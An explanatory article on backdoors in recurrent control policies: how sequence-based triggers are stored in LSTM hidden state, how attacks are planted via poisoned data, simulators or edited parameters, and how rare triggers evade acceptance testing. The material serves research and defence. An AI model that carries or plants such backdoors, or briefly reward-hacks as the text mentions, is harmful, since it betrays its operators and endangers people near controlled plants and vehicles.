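# Backdoors in recurrent control policies that are triggered by sequences over time

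## What is a backdoor in a control policy?

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements into actions, such as the rule a thermostat uses to switch a boiler on and off. For robots, drones and cars, engineers now often train a neural network to produce these actions instead of writing the rule themselves, and a trained network can contain behaviour its owner never asked for. A backdoor is such behaviour that someone added on purpose. A backdoored policy works normally until a hidden condition, called the trigger, is met, and then it works against its owner's interests. The trigger can appear in a single measurement or as a pattern across several measurements that each look normal on their own.

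### A controller and its training

In a water system where a pump fills a town's tank, a sensor reports the water level every ten seconds and a controller sets the pump's speed. The reported level is the observation, the pump speed is the action, and the policy is the function that maps observations to actions. Control engineers call the tank and its pipes the plant. In machine learning terms, the plant is the environment and the controller is the agent (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

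Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the environment supplies its state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. For the tank, the designer might give one point for every step on which the level stays between 40% and 80%, and subtract a thousand for an overflow. An episode is one run from start to finish, which here could be a simulated day of 8,640 steps, cut short if the tank overflows.

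Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy gives a rule of thumb that $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of about $T$ steps, so a tank controller with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a horizon of about 100 steps, or 17 minutes. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions leading to high returns become more likely. Nobody writes down rules such as "below 45%, speed up", so the owner gets a long list of numbers and cannot read it the way an engineer reads a control program.

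### Why designers give policies memory

A sensor reading of 60% can come from a tank that is filling or one that is draining, and the right pump speed differs between the two. The full state of the system includes the flow in, the flow out and perhaps a half-stuck valve, none of which the sensor reports. This is called partial observability, meaning that one observation does not reveal the full state. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists blocked views and noisy sensors as typical causes.

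Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, put the condition formally. Write $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action at step $t$. Under partial observability,

$$P(\text{next observation and reward} \mid o_t, a_t, \text{earlier steps}) \neq P(\text{next observation and reward} \mid o_t, a_t).$$

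Older readings and actions still improve the forecast of what comes next. The actions matter as much as the readings. A two-point rise is routine when the pump is running, but when the pump is off it means water is getting in some other way.

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it cannot use any of this. The simplest remedy is to feed the policy the last few observations together. That works for the tank's rate of change, but Murphy points out that a fixed window misses anything that depends on the more distant past. Feeding in the entire history is impractical because it grows with every step. Designers therefore usually have the network keep a running summary, which it updates from the latest observation, the latest action and the previous summary. Tao and colleagues illustrate the need with a version of Battleship in which the only observation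 is whether the last shot hit, so a policy cannot play sensibly without some record of where it has already fired.

A policy that carries such a summary from one step to the next is a recurrent policy. Transformers, the other common choice, instead look back over a fixed window of past inputs. On several simulated movement tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent policies given only part of the state outperformed memoryless policies given all of it. This suggests that some of the benefit of recurrent networks comes from the architecture itself, rather than from making up for missing information.

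### The LSTM

The simplest recurrent network mixes its old summary with the new input at every step, and older information fades exponentially fast. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this. It keeps its long-term memory in a separate vector, the cell state, and uses three gates to control what enters that vector, what stays in it and what leaves it. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, give the update equations, which in slightly tidied notation are:

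$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x_t$ is the input at step $t$: for the tank, the level reading and perhaps the last pump speed.
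- $c_t$ is the cell state, and $h_t$ is the vector that the LSTM passes on to the rest of the network and also feeds back to itself at the next step. Together they make up the hidden state, though many papers keep that name for $h_t$ alone.
- $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates. (This $o_t$ is unrelated to the observation, an unlucky but standard clash.)
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that each gate entry works like a valve between shut and open. The function $\tanh$ squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1.
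- The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the parameters that training sets. They stay fixed once the policy is in use.
- $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The fourth line, the most important, computes the new cell state by adding the old one, scaled by the forget gate, to new content, scaled by the input gate. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.8 and its input gate is shut. If the forget gate is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the value is left after ten steps. If the gate is 0.999, the entry is still about 0.72 after a hundred steps, which for the tank is nearly 17 minutes. The gates depend on the input, so a network can hold a value for a long time and then drop it when a particular reading arrives.

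The equations don't limit what such an entry can record. It could track the town's evening demand or whether a certain pattern of readings has occurred. Recurrent policies interest attackers because they can track such patterns.

### Backdoors, adversarial examples and faults

The modern use of "backdoor" goes back to image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US street signs but to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. Accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than one percentage point. The paper defines a trigger broadly, as a secret property of the input that the attacker chooses, and the sticker is one example.

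A control policy outputs actions, and each action affects the next observation. In a classifier, a single wrong label is already a complete error, but a wrong pump setting for ten seconds does almost nothing to a large tank. To do damage, a backdoor in a control policy usually has to corrupt a run of decisions. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as two policies inside one network, one maximising the user's reward and the other the attacker's, with the trigger switching between them. If the attacker's policy stays active after the trigger has gone, the backdoor has a persistent effect.

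An instant trigger lies within a single observation. For the tank, it might be a reading of exactly 63.72%, after which the policy runs the pump at full speed. TrojDRL, an attack published by Kiourti and colleagues in 2020, uses this type of trigger. A sequence trigger is a condition on several successive observations or actions, so a memoryless policy cannot respond to it unless the policy's input includes a window of past readings.

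Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, since in both cases a strange input produces bad behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misbehave. The model need not have been tampered with, so the attacker has to search after training for a weakness that happens to exist. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and can pick a trigger that is convenient or hard to notice. Gu and colleagues argue that preventing adversarial examples would not prevent backdoors. This seems right, because neural networks are meant to detect properties of an input and respond to them in special ways.

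Ordinary training faults are harder to tell apart from backdoors by behaviour alone. If the designer penalises a low tank level but forgets to penalise an overflow, the policy may learn to keep the tank full to the brim. Murphy calls the general problem reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward from a badly specified reward function while doing something the user did not want. Such a fault is unintended and tends to appear in normal operation, where testing can find it. Vassilev and colleagues stress that a backdoor's trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. Still, an engineer who sees the tank overflow once after an unusual series of readings cannot immediately tell whether a training fault or a backdoor caused it.

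### How a backdoor gets in

Training is expensive, so people outsource it. In Gu and colleagues' first scenario, the user sends a network design and training data to a contractor and gets back the trained parameters. Yu and colleagues assume the same arrangement for control policies, which gives the attacker control over the training process, the rewards and some of the data.

An attacker can also spread a backdoor through a downloaded model, without any contract with the victim. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who takes a published policy, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it again. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents a method that skips this training by editing the parameters of a finished policy directly, without any data. Further training by the user does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored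 US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), training game-playing agents further against normal opponents lowered the trigger's success rate by only 5%.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training data, which in reinforcement learning consists of stored records of state, action and reward. By altering a few of these records, the attacker can attach a high reward to a trigger paired with a chosen action, so that the policy learns to link the two. The attack in *SleeperNets* (2024) succeeded in the Atari game Breakout by poisoning only 0.001% of the data. Gaining access is the difficult part, because tampering with records during training can require malicious software on the victim's machine.

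A poisoned simulator avoids that difficulty. Earlier attacks depended on the rewards, but many simulators only receive actions and return states, while the user computes the rewards separately. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger, and if the agent then fails to take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for several steps. Random control yields little reward in almost any task, so under the user's own reward function the agent learns to take the attacker's action when the trigger appears. The backdoor also worked on hardware. A small wheeled robot that normally waited its turn at an intersection accelerated when the trigger appeared and crashed. The owner of the tank would run the same risk by training on a free hydraulic simulator from an unknown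 source.

### Two measures

Researchers judge a backdoored policy by its attack success rate and its clean performance. The attack success rate is the share of trigger appearances that produce the intended harm. If the trigger appears 200 times and the tank overflows in 190 of those cases, the attack success rate is 95%. Clean performance is how well the policy does its ordinary task when no trigger is present, often given as a fraction of what a normally trained policy achieves. If a normally trained controller scores 8,000 points in a simulated day and the backdoored one scores 7,760, clean performance is 97%.

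Studies define a backdoor's success differently, which matters when comparing them. Rathbun and colleagues measure whether the policy takes the attacker's chosen action or, for continuous actions such as pump speed, how far its action is from the chosen one. Yu and colleagues measure whether performance drops. If the attacker's chosen action is ten seconds of full pumping, a tank policy that does this after every trigger scores 100% on the first definition but may score close to zero on the second.

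An attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high ordinary performance, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. The attack in *SleeperNets* reached 100% success on all six tasks while its policies kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's performance. A rival method, BadRL-M, had slightly better ordinary performance in two driving tasks, but its triggers worked only 0.2% and 44.1% of the time, which makes the first of those policies practically harmless. An attack can also do poorly on both measures. When Ma and colleagues added backdoors to finished robot-control policies, the average success rate was 0.178 and ordinary performance was 0.745. Changes to the training method raised these to 0.418 and 0.915, still well below the *SleeperNets* figures.

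The attacker needs the policy to perform well without the trigger because the buyer checks that performance. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out data. A tank owner would likewise run the controller through some simulated days and reject it if it scored badly. More testing of this kind helps very little if the trigger is rare. If the trigger appears by chance in one episode in a million, ten thousand test episodes have about a 1% chance of containing it at least once.

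## What makes a trigger depend on a sequence?

A trigger depends on a sequence when no single observation is enough to tell whether it has occurred. For the tank, the condition "the level reads 63.72%" can be checked with one reading. The condition "the level rose above 67%, stayed there for one more reading and fell back" takes four readings to check, and the last may be a common value such as 66%.

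### A definition

Write the history at step $t$ as everything the policy has observed and done so far:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A trigger is a rule $\tau$ that returns 1 for a history in which the hidden condition has just been met, and 0 for any other history. If $\tau$ needs only the last observation $o_t$, the trigger is instant. A sequence trigger can return different values for two histories that end in the same observation. A practical test is to keep the last observation, replace everything before it with an ordinary run, and check whether the condition still holds.

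*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Its example of an instant trigger is a 3×3-pixel patch, and its example of a sequential one is a set of actions over four consecutive time steps. It counts both patterns in the observations and interactions between agents as sequential if they span several steps.

An instant trigger is still an instant trigger when it is repeated. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on controllers for mobile phone networks, compares attacks that share one trigger pattern but differ in timing. Its version of TrojDRL alters every observation in a chosen episode, its version of SleeperNets alters one unbroken stretch, and BadRL alters only the steps at which the choice of action matters most. In all three, training ties the harmful action to the altered observation itself, so fifty altered observations are fifty instant triggers in a row.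 A policy would have a sequence trigger if it took the harmful action only once it had received three altered observations.

Whether a trigger counts as a sequence trigger also depends on what the observation contains. "The level has just risen by two points" is a sequence trigger for a tank controller that receives only the level. If the controller also receives the rate of change, the same condition is an instant trigger.

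### Trigger length and effect length

Trigger length is the number of successive steps needed to tell whether the trigger has just occurred, and effect length is the number of steps the hidden behaviour then lasts. The attacker can set them independently. In their cloud-scheduling experiments, Yu and colleagues used two four-step triggers, with effects of seven and four steps, and a six-step trigger with a three-step effect. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy could also register a trigger and change its behaviour only later, when an important decision comes up.

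*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022), a paper on backdoors in self-driving cars, compares seven attacks by trigger type and how long the effect lasts. TrojDRL has an instant trigger, and its effect stops when the trigger does. The attack by Yang and colleagues also has an instant trigger, a coloured patch that appears for one step, but the agent then heads for the attacker's destination for the rest of the run. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) combines a sequence trigger with a persistent effect. An opponent in a simulated contact sport stands still for a number of steps, and the victim then tries to lose the match.

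The remaining case is a sequence trigger with a short effect, as in *Fox in the Henhouse*. The opponent in an Atari game makes four idle moves, the victim responds with four moves of the attacker's choosing, and then the victim plays normally again. Yu and Liu instead cite Ashcraft and Karra (2021), *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, which looks like a mistake because each of that paper's triggers is visible in a single observation.

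| | Short effect | Persistent effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Instant trigger** | TrojDRL. No memory needed. | Yang and colleagues. Memory needed after the trigger. |
| **Sequence trigger** | *Fox in the Henhouse*. Memory needed during the trigger and the short response. | Wang and colleagues. Memory needed during and after the trigger. |

The distinction affects whether a defender can detect a trigger by testing single observations. Such tests could in principle reveal the patch used by Yang and colleagues, even though their attack needed a recurrent policy, but they would never reveal a trigger of four idle moves in a row.

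### What a memoryless policy cannot do

Write $\pi(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a memoryless policy takes action $a$ on seeing $o$. For any two histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in $o$,

$$P(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid o) = P(a \mid h') \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

A memoryless policy acts the same way after any two histories that end in the same observation, even if only one of them contains the trigger. It can therefore respond to a past event only if the event has left a trace in the present observation.

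The argument extends to partial traces. Let $D_1$ be the distribution of the current observation when the trigger has just occurred, and $D_0$ its distribution at ordinary steps. For a memoryless policy,

$$|P(a \mid \text{trigger}) - P(a \mid \text{no trigger})| \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_o |D_1(o) - D_0(o)|.$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no observation in common. Suppose that 70% of the tank's ordinary readings fall in a middle band, and that the trigger's final reading always falls in that band, with the same distribution as the ordinary readings there. The distance is then 0.3. A memoryless policy that pumps at full speed after every trigger must also do so on 70% of ordinary steps, which no buyer would accept.

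Yu and Liu's experiments fit this limit fairly well. Their trigger is a nearby car that changes lane and speed in a set order over four or five steps, and the attack succeeds if the self-driving car crashes within a planned time afterwards. They trained the same backdoors into several networks, including a memoryless one that uses an attention mechanism to weigh the surrounding cars, and a recurrent one with the same mechanism.

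| Scenario | Memoryless: attack success | Memoryless: crash rate without trigger | Recurrent: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trigger 1 | 4% | 7% | 100% |
| Highway, trigger 2 | 5% | 6% | 100% |
| Two-way road | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 31% | 36% | 98.5% |

The trigger made almost no difference to the memoryless policy on the highway and the two-way road. The roundabout result is harder to interpret because the ordinary crash rate covers a whole run, while attack success covers a shorter period. The 31% attack success there could reflect bad driving, or the attacker's final position could have revealed part of the trigger. Memory alone wasn't sufficient, since a recurrent network without the attention mechanism reached only 33% to 79% attack success.

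### Policies that see the last few frames

The same proof applies to a policy that receives a window of the last $k$ observations instead of a single one. Such a policy acts the same way after any two histories that share their last $k$ observations. A trigger that takes $n$ observations to recognise must therefore fit in the window, so $n \leq k$. It stays fully visible for $k - n + 1$ decisions, and then its oldest observation drops out.

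The policies in *Fox in the Henhouse* received the ten most recent frames. Showing four idle moves takes five frames, one before the first move and one after each move. The whole trigger therefore stays in view for six decisions, and the attack needs four. Policies with no memory beyond this window responded to 31–67% of triggers. LSTM policies given the same ten frames responded to 39–91%, and did better in every matched comparison. The limit proved above can't explain this gap, because the trigger fits in the window. The paper attributes the gap to the LSTM's better handling of long-term dependencies, which would mean the networks differ in what they learn easily.

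A window also gives less protection against persistent effects than the formula suggests. If the window includes the policy's own past actions, the policy can use them as memory. It could respond to the trigger with an unusual pump setting, read that setting from its window at the next step, and repeat it indefinitely, even after the trigger has left the window.

### When the environment does the remembering

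A memoryless policy can still react to past events if their effects persist in the environment. After five minutes of full pumping, the tank may be at 90%, a level that never occurs in normal operation. The policy could have learned to keep pumping at such levels, in which case the attack would need a trigger only to start.

An opponent's body can store information in the same way. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, describes the triggering state in attacks by an opponent as the product of both agents' states and the opponent's trigger action. Wang and colleagues tried a bent left arm as one trigger. If the victim's observation includes the opponent's joint angles, a single observation shows the bent arm, however many steps the opponent took to get into position. A single observation can also show that the opponent is standing still, but not whether it has been still for one step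 or ten.

In the scheduling task of Yu and colleagues, the policy assigns computing jobs to ten machines and sees the waiting times at nine of them. A run of large jobs makes those waiting times longer, so a memoryless scheduler could respond to a large amount of recent work. But two large jobs followed by a small one leave roughly the same backlog as a small one followed by two large ones. A trigger that depends on the order of the jobs therefore leaves much less of a trace in the waiting times than one that depends on their total size.

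A trigger therefore doesn't depend on a sequence just because the attacker acts over several steps. If the last observation always reveals the attacker's behaviour, the trigger is effectively instant for the policy, and methods that examine single observations can in principle find it.

### Is a backdoored policy still Markovian?

A policy is Markovian if its action depends only on the current state. In *Plan2Cleanse*, a paper on detecting backdoors by search, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) write that even a policy with a multi-step trigger "remains Markovian". They reason that the states divide into two disjoint sets, normal and triggered, and that the policy plays to win in normal states and to fail in triggered ones.

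The division works only if the state includes the trigger's status. Suppose the tank is at 66% with the same flows in and out on two occasions, and the trigger has just occurred on one of them. The physical state is the same both times, so it would have to belong to both parts. A larger state $\tilde{s}_t = (s_t, m_t)$ avoids this overlap, where $s_t$ is the physical state and $m_t$ records how much of the trigger has occurred and whether the hidden behaviour is on. The policy is Markovian in $\tilde{s}_t$. Adding memory to the state in this way would make any rule with a finite memory Markovian, so the statement is correct on this reading but gives little information about what the policy has to remember.

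The policy does not observe $m_t$. Chen and colleagues model their attack on that of Wang and colleagues, who wrote a victim program with an explicit "triggered" variable and then trained an LSTM to imitate it. They left the attacker's trigger flag out of the recorded states, so the LSTM had to infer from the observations whether the trigger had occurred. Yang and colleagues likewise treat "the trigger has appeared" as a part of the full state that the agent does not observe.

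To rewind a simulation to an earlier moment and try a different continuation, a tester needs to restore the policy's hidden state, which contains $m_t$, as well as the water level and the flows. Otherwise, $m_t$ may lack the part of a trigger that came before that moment, or may record a trigger that came after it.

### A toy trigger that counts

A policy has to remember very little to detect a sequence. Suppose the tank's readings are divided into low (below 53%), middle (53% to 67%) and high (above 67%), and the trigger is middle, high, high, middle. A small state machine can detect this trigger by storing one number, the count of trigger steps matched so far, and updating it with each reading.

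| Steps matched so far | Next reading low | Next reading middle | Next reading high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (middle) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (middle, high) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (middle, high, high) | 0 | trigger complete | 0 |

The first three readings in the sequence 66, 68, 68, 66 raise the count from 0 to 3, and the fourth completes the trigger. The sequence 68, 66, 66, 66 also ends at 66, but with a count of only 1. A wrong reading can leave the count above zero. After middle and high, a second middle reading breaks the match but could start a new one, so the count drops to 1.

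The effect needs its own memory. If the attacker wants five minutes of full pumping, which is 30 steps, the machine needs a countdown of 30 states on top of the four in the table, for a total of 34. If the pumping is to continue permanently, one "on" state is enough, for a total of five, but the network has to hold that state for much longer.

### How many sequences are there?

With $m$ possible readings per step and $n$ steps, there are $m^n$ sequences. Three levels over four steps give $3^4 = 81$ sequences, which a tester could try in an afternoon. Twenty levels over six steps give $20^6$, or 64 million. If the trigger also specifies which of five pump speeds the policy chose at each step, the number rises to $100^6$, a trillion.

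A short, coarse trigger is of little use to the attacker because it would go off by accident too often. A day of 8,640 readings contains 8,637 overlapping runs of four. If all 81 sequences were equally likely, the toy trigger would go off by accident about 107 times a day. On the same assumption, a given sequence out of the 64 million would turn up about once in 20 years.

Real tanks don't produce all sequences equally often, and many sequences can't occur at all. Suppose the twenty levels are bands of two percentage points and the water can move by at most one band in ten seconds. Each reading after the first then has at most three possible values, so fewer than $20 \times 3^5 = 4{,}860$ six-step sequences are physically possible. A tester who knows the tank could try them all. A typical one would also occur by chance once or twice a day, which is far too often for the attacker.

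The attacker can make the trigger rare again by using finer readings, choosing a possible but unusual sequence, or making the trigger longer. Under the one-band rule, the number of possible sequences passes 64 million at about fifteen steps. But longer triggers require more of the policy's memory. Yu and Liu kept theirs to at most ten steps for this reason, while Wang and colleagues tested triggers of 5 to 100 steps.

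A trigger usually covers a set of sequences rather than a single one, because an attacker can't reproduce exact values. In one of Yu and Liu's highway triggers, for example, the attacker's car has to reach a speed between 24.5 and 25.5 metres per second at one step. If a six-step tank trigger accepts two of the twenty levels at each step, $2^6 = 64$ of the 64 million possible sequences activate the backdoor instead of one. This makes the trigger easier for the attacker to set off and for a tester to find.

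### Two cases that sound like sequence triggers

Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger "in-distribution" if it is a pattern in an observation that the environment can produce by itself. They call any other trigger a "simple" trigger. An example is a pixel that changes to a colour the game never shows there. They tested both types on three tasks.

Experiments in the Atari game Boxing used two simple triggers. One multiplied the contents of the game's memory by ten and took the remainder after division by 255, and the other greyed out the top left corner of the picture. A fully connected network processed the memory readings, and a convolutional network, the standard design for images, processed the pictures. Neither network was recurrent. The agents averaged 52 points without a trigger, and −66 and −60 with the triggers.

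The second task, LavaWorld, is a grid in which the agent has to reach a green square through a gap in a river of lava. Three extra lava squares lie somewhere on the grid. The trigger is a cross or T pattern that these squares form with the river, and the agent is supposed to walk into the lava when it sees this pattern. Ashcraft and Karra used a convolutional network and deliberately left out the recurrent part of the standard design. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

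In the third task, Pursuit, four agents must surround a fleeing one. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer with a reward for being one step away from completing the circle and a penalty for completing it. Its average reward settled at around 250, which means the pursuer often got into position and then held back. It is doubtful whether this counts as a backdoor, because a normal capture has to pass through the same position, so the condition would come up whenever the team was about to succeed. The paper also gives no score for the retrained pursuer without the trigger.

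The greyed corner, the altered memory readings, the lava cross and the nearly closed circle are each present in a single observation, so none of them is a sequence trigger. The best evidence comes from LavaWorld, where a policy without memory told the two conditions apart 94 times in 100, which, as argued above, it could not have done unless the trigger was in view. Yu and Liu nevertheless list the paper as using a trigger on a sequence of actions. An earlier paper on cloud scheduling by Yu, Liu and colleagues describes it once as a sequence of actions and once, correctly, as observable in a single observation. The confusion is understandable, because agents have to act for several steps before some of these patterns arise. Ashcraft and Karra also mention a possible trigger in the game Breakout, in which the ball has a particular position, speed and direction. In their example the observation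 includes all three, so the trigger would be instant. If the policy instead saw one still picture of the game at each step, it would need at least two pictures to judge the speed, and the same condition would be a sequence trigger.

The other case is SpecDRL, an attack from ICML 2026. The paper's title, *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests a trigger that extends over a trajectory, meaning a whole run of states and actions. SpecDRL hides the trigger in the state directions to which the policy is least sensitive, poisons the most influential time steps, and adjusts the rewards so that the agent's estimates of future reward stay consistent. On 12 Atari games, the attack succeeded almost every time and left ordinary performance intact.

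SpecDRL uses the trajectory only to select the time steps at which the attacker inserts the trigger during training. It ranks the steps by return-to-go, the reward still to come in the episode, and by temporal-difference error, the gap between the predicted value of a state and a fresh estimate made one step later. The trigger itself is a perturbation of a single state, so on this description it is instant, like BadRL's. A defender can look for it by examining one observation at a time, although the perturbation may be too faint to notice.

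## How does a recurrent policy remember a trigger?

A recurrent policy can store a trigger in a few entries of its hidden state, which take one value before the trigger and another after it. The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a backdoor into an LSTM, recorded its internal values and then changed some of them by hand. Their trigger is instant, so the experiment only tests memory of a trigger that has already appeared.

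### A patch that lasts one step

The agent starts in the bottom row of a square grid and has to reach the top right corner without falling into any holes, whose positions change from run to run. The attacker wants it to go to the top left corner instead. The agent observes only the 3×3 block of squares around it, so it can't see either corner for most of the way. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in this block for a single step. In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues ran the same agent twice through the same grid. It went to the top right without the patch and to the top left when the patch appeared at step 12.

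The agent trained in two versions of the grid. In the normal version, the user's rewards apply throughout. In the trojan version, a patch appears at a random step, and the attacker's rewards replace the user's from then on. In either version, the agent gets 1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or otherwise failing, and 0 at every other step. The two versions look the same once the patch has gone, so the agent can earn the reward in both only if it retains some trace of the patch internally. Training therefore favours parameters that preserve such a trace.

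A network that learns a second task often loses the first. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues adjusted the mix of episodes to the agent's results. If $P_c$ is its current performance in the normal version and $P_t$ its performance in the trojan version, then

$$P(\text{next episode is trojan}) = 0.5 + P_c - P_t.$$

When the policy performs equally well in the normal and trojan versions, each version supplies half the training episodes. If its performance is 0.9 in the normal version and 0.6 in the trojan one, 80% of the episodes come from the trojan version until the gap closes. Training also began with small, simple grids and moved on to harder ones.

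The policy had two LSTM layers, with 64 and 32 units. Each unit has one entry in the cell state and one output, so the whole hidden state is 192 numbers. Yang and colleagues trained this agent on 17×17 grids with 30 holes, alongside a clean agent of the same design that was never trained on the trojan version. Without the trigger, the two agents reached the user's corner in 94.8% and 93.4% of runs. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, which must be a mistake. The clean agent probably had the higher figure, but the difference is small.

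### Results in other grids

Both agents then faced grids of other sizes, with 1,000 runs per configuration. Success with the trigger means reaching the attacker's corner.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
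| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19×19 | 38 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23×23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 23×23 | 46 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The trigger worked in more than 90% of runs in most grids, including some much larger than the training grid. It worked least often in the 7×7 grid with seven holes. Yang and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid the trigger appears before the cell state has settled into its usual range, so the network responds poorly. Crowding may also have lowered the success rate, because the agent may already be close to the user's corner when the patch appears and have to cross the grid again between the holes. Doubling the number of holes in the 11×11 grid cut the trigger's success from 90.6% to 70.1%, which is consistent with this explanation.

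### Three kinds of unit

To find the memory, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times through 27×27 grids with 90 to 100 holes, with and without a patch at step 12. They then compared each unit's average value over time. In some units, the value jumped when the patch appeared and soon returned to normal (an impulse response). Others hardly reacted. In a few, the value left the normal range and stayed outside it for a long time (a step response).

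The clean agent had units of the first two kinds but none with a step response, so it detected the patch but did not remember it. In the backdoored agent, Yang and colleagues manually changed the values of some step-type units while the agent was crossing the grid. The agent still avoided the holes but headed for the other corner. The researchers could send it to the attacker's corner without a patch, or back to the usual corner after it had seen one.

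The intervention is better evidence than the recordings, in which a unit could change after the trigger merely because the agent took a new route. In the intervention, the agent's position stayed the same and only the stored value changed, yet the goal changed too. The memory is therefore in the hidden state, in units that are at least partly separate from those used for navigation. The trained parameters contain the rule for setting and reading these units, but they don't change when the trigger appears, so they cannot record whether it has appeared.

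Yang and colleagues conjecture that an LSTM keeps such long-term information in very few cells. Their results fit this, but they don't report how many units they changed, how often the switch worked or what happened when they changed other units instead. Other units might carry copies of the same information. A step response also doesn't prove that an agent has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues propose monitoring or resetting such units as a defence, but they expect that a clean agent would need them too in some grids, for example to keep going through a long U-turn out of a dead end.

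### How the gates hold a value, and for how long

The LSTM equations can produce both the impulse and the step response. Suppose one entry of the cell state is at 0 when the patch appears. The input gate opens and raises the entry to 0.9, then shuts. With a forget gate of 0.5, the entry falls below 0.03 after five more steps, which is an impulse. With a forget gate of 0.99, it is still at 0.78 after 14 steps, which is a step response. Fourteen steps is about the minimum an agent needs to finish crossing a 27×27 grid if the patch appears at step 12. The later layers of the network receive this value together with the current view, and training can make them respond to it by steering the agent left.

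A sequence trigger could use the same parts. Each matching observation would add, say, 0.3 to an entry, and any wrong observation would close the forget gate, which clears the entry. The entry would then track progress through the sequence, like the step counter in the toy tank trigger.

Stored values fade, however. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, give the formula for a unit that receives no further input after step $t_0$:

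$$c_t = f^{\,t-t_0}\, c_{t_0}, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{\ln f} = \frac{1}{\ln(1+e^{-b_f})}.$$

Here $f$ is the forget gate, $b_f$ is its bias, and $T$ is the number of steps the stored value takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. Suppose a tank controller takes one step every ten seconds, and its hidden behaviour continues until the stored value has halved. The behaviour then lasts as follows.

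| Forget gate | Bias needed | Steps until the value halves | Time in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | about a minute |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | 11.5 minutes |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 | 1.9 hours |
| 0.99992 | 9.4 | 8,640 | one day |

Long-lasting effects require a forget gate extremely close to 1. If the average gate in the last row were lower by less than a thousandth, at 0.999, the effect would end after two hours. An attacker can avoid this requirement by making the damage quick, which is the purpose of the fast-failing agent in *BACKDOORL*.

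One long-lived unit is enough to remember the trigger, though, even if the rest of the network forgets quickly. In one layer of the language models that Mahto and colleagues built, 80% of the units had a $T$ below 20 steps, and the others ranged up to the thousands. Designers who expect long dependencies sometimes start training with high forget-gate biases, a method that *Slower is Better* (2021) traces to Tallec and Ollivier. This presumably also makes a long-lasting backdoor easier to train.

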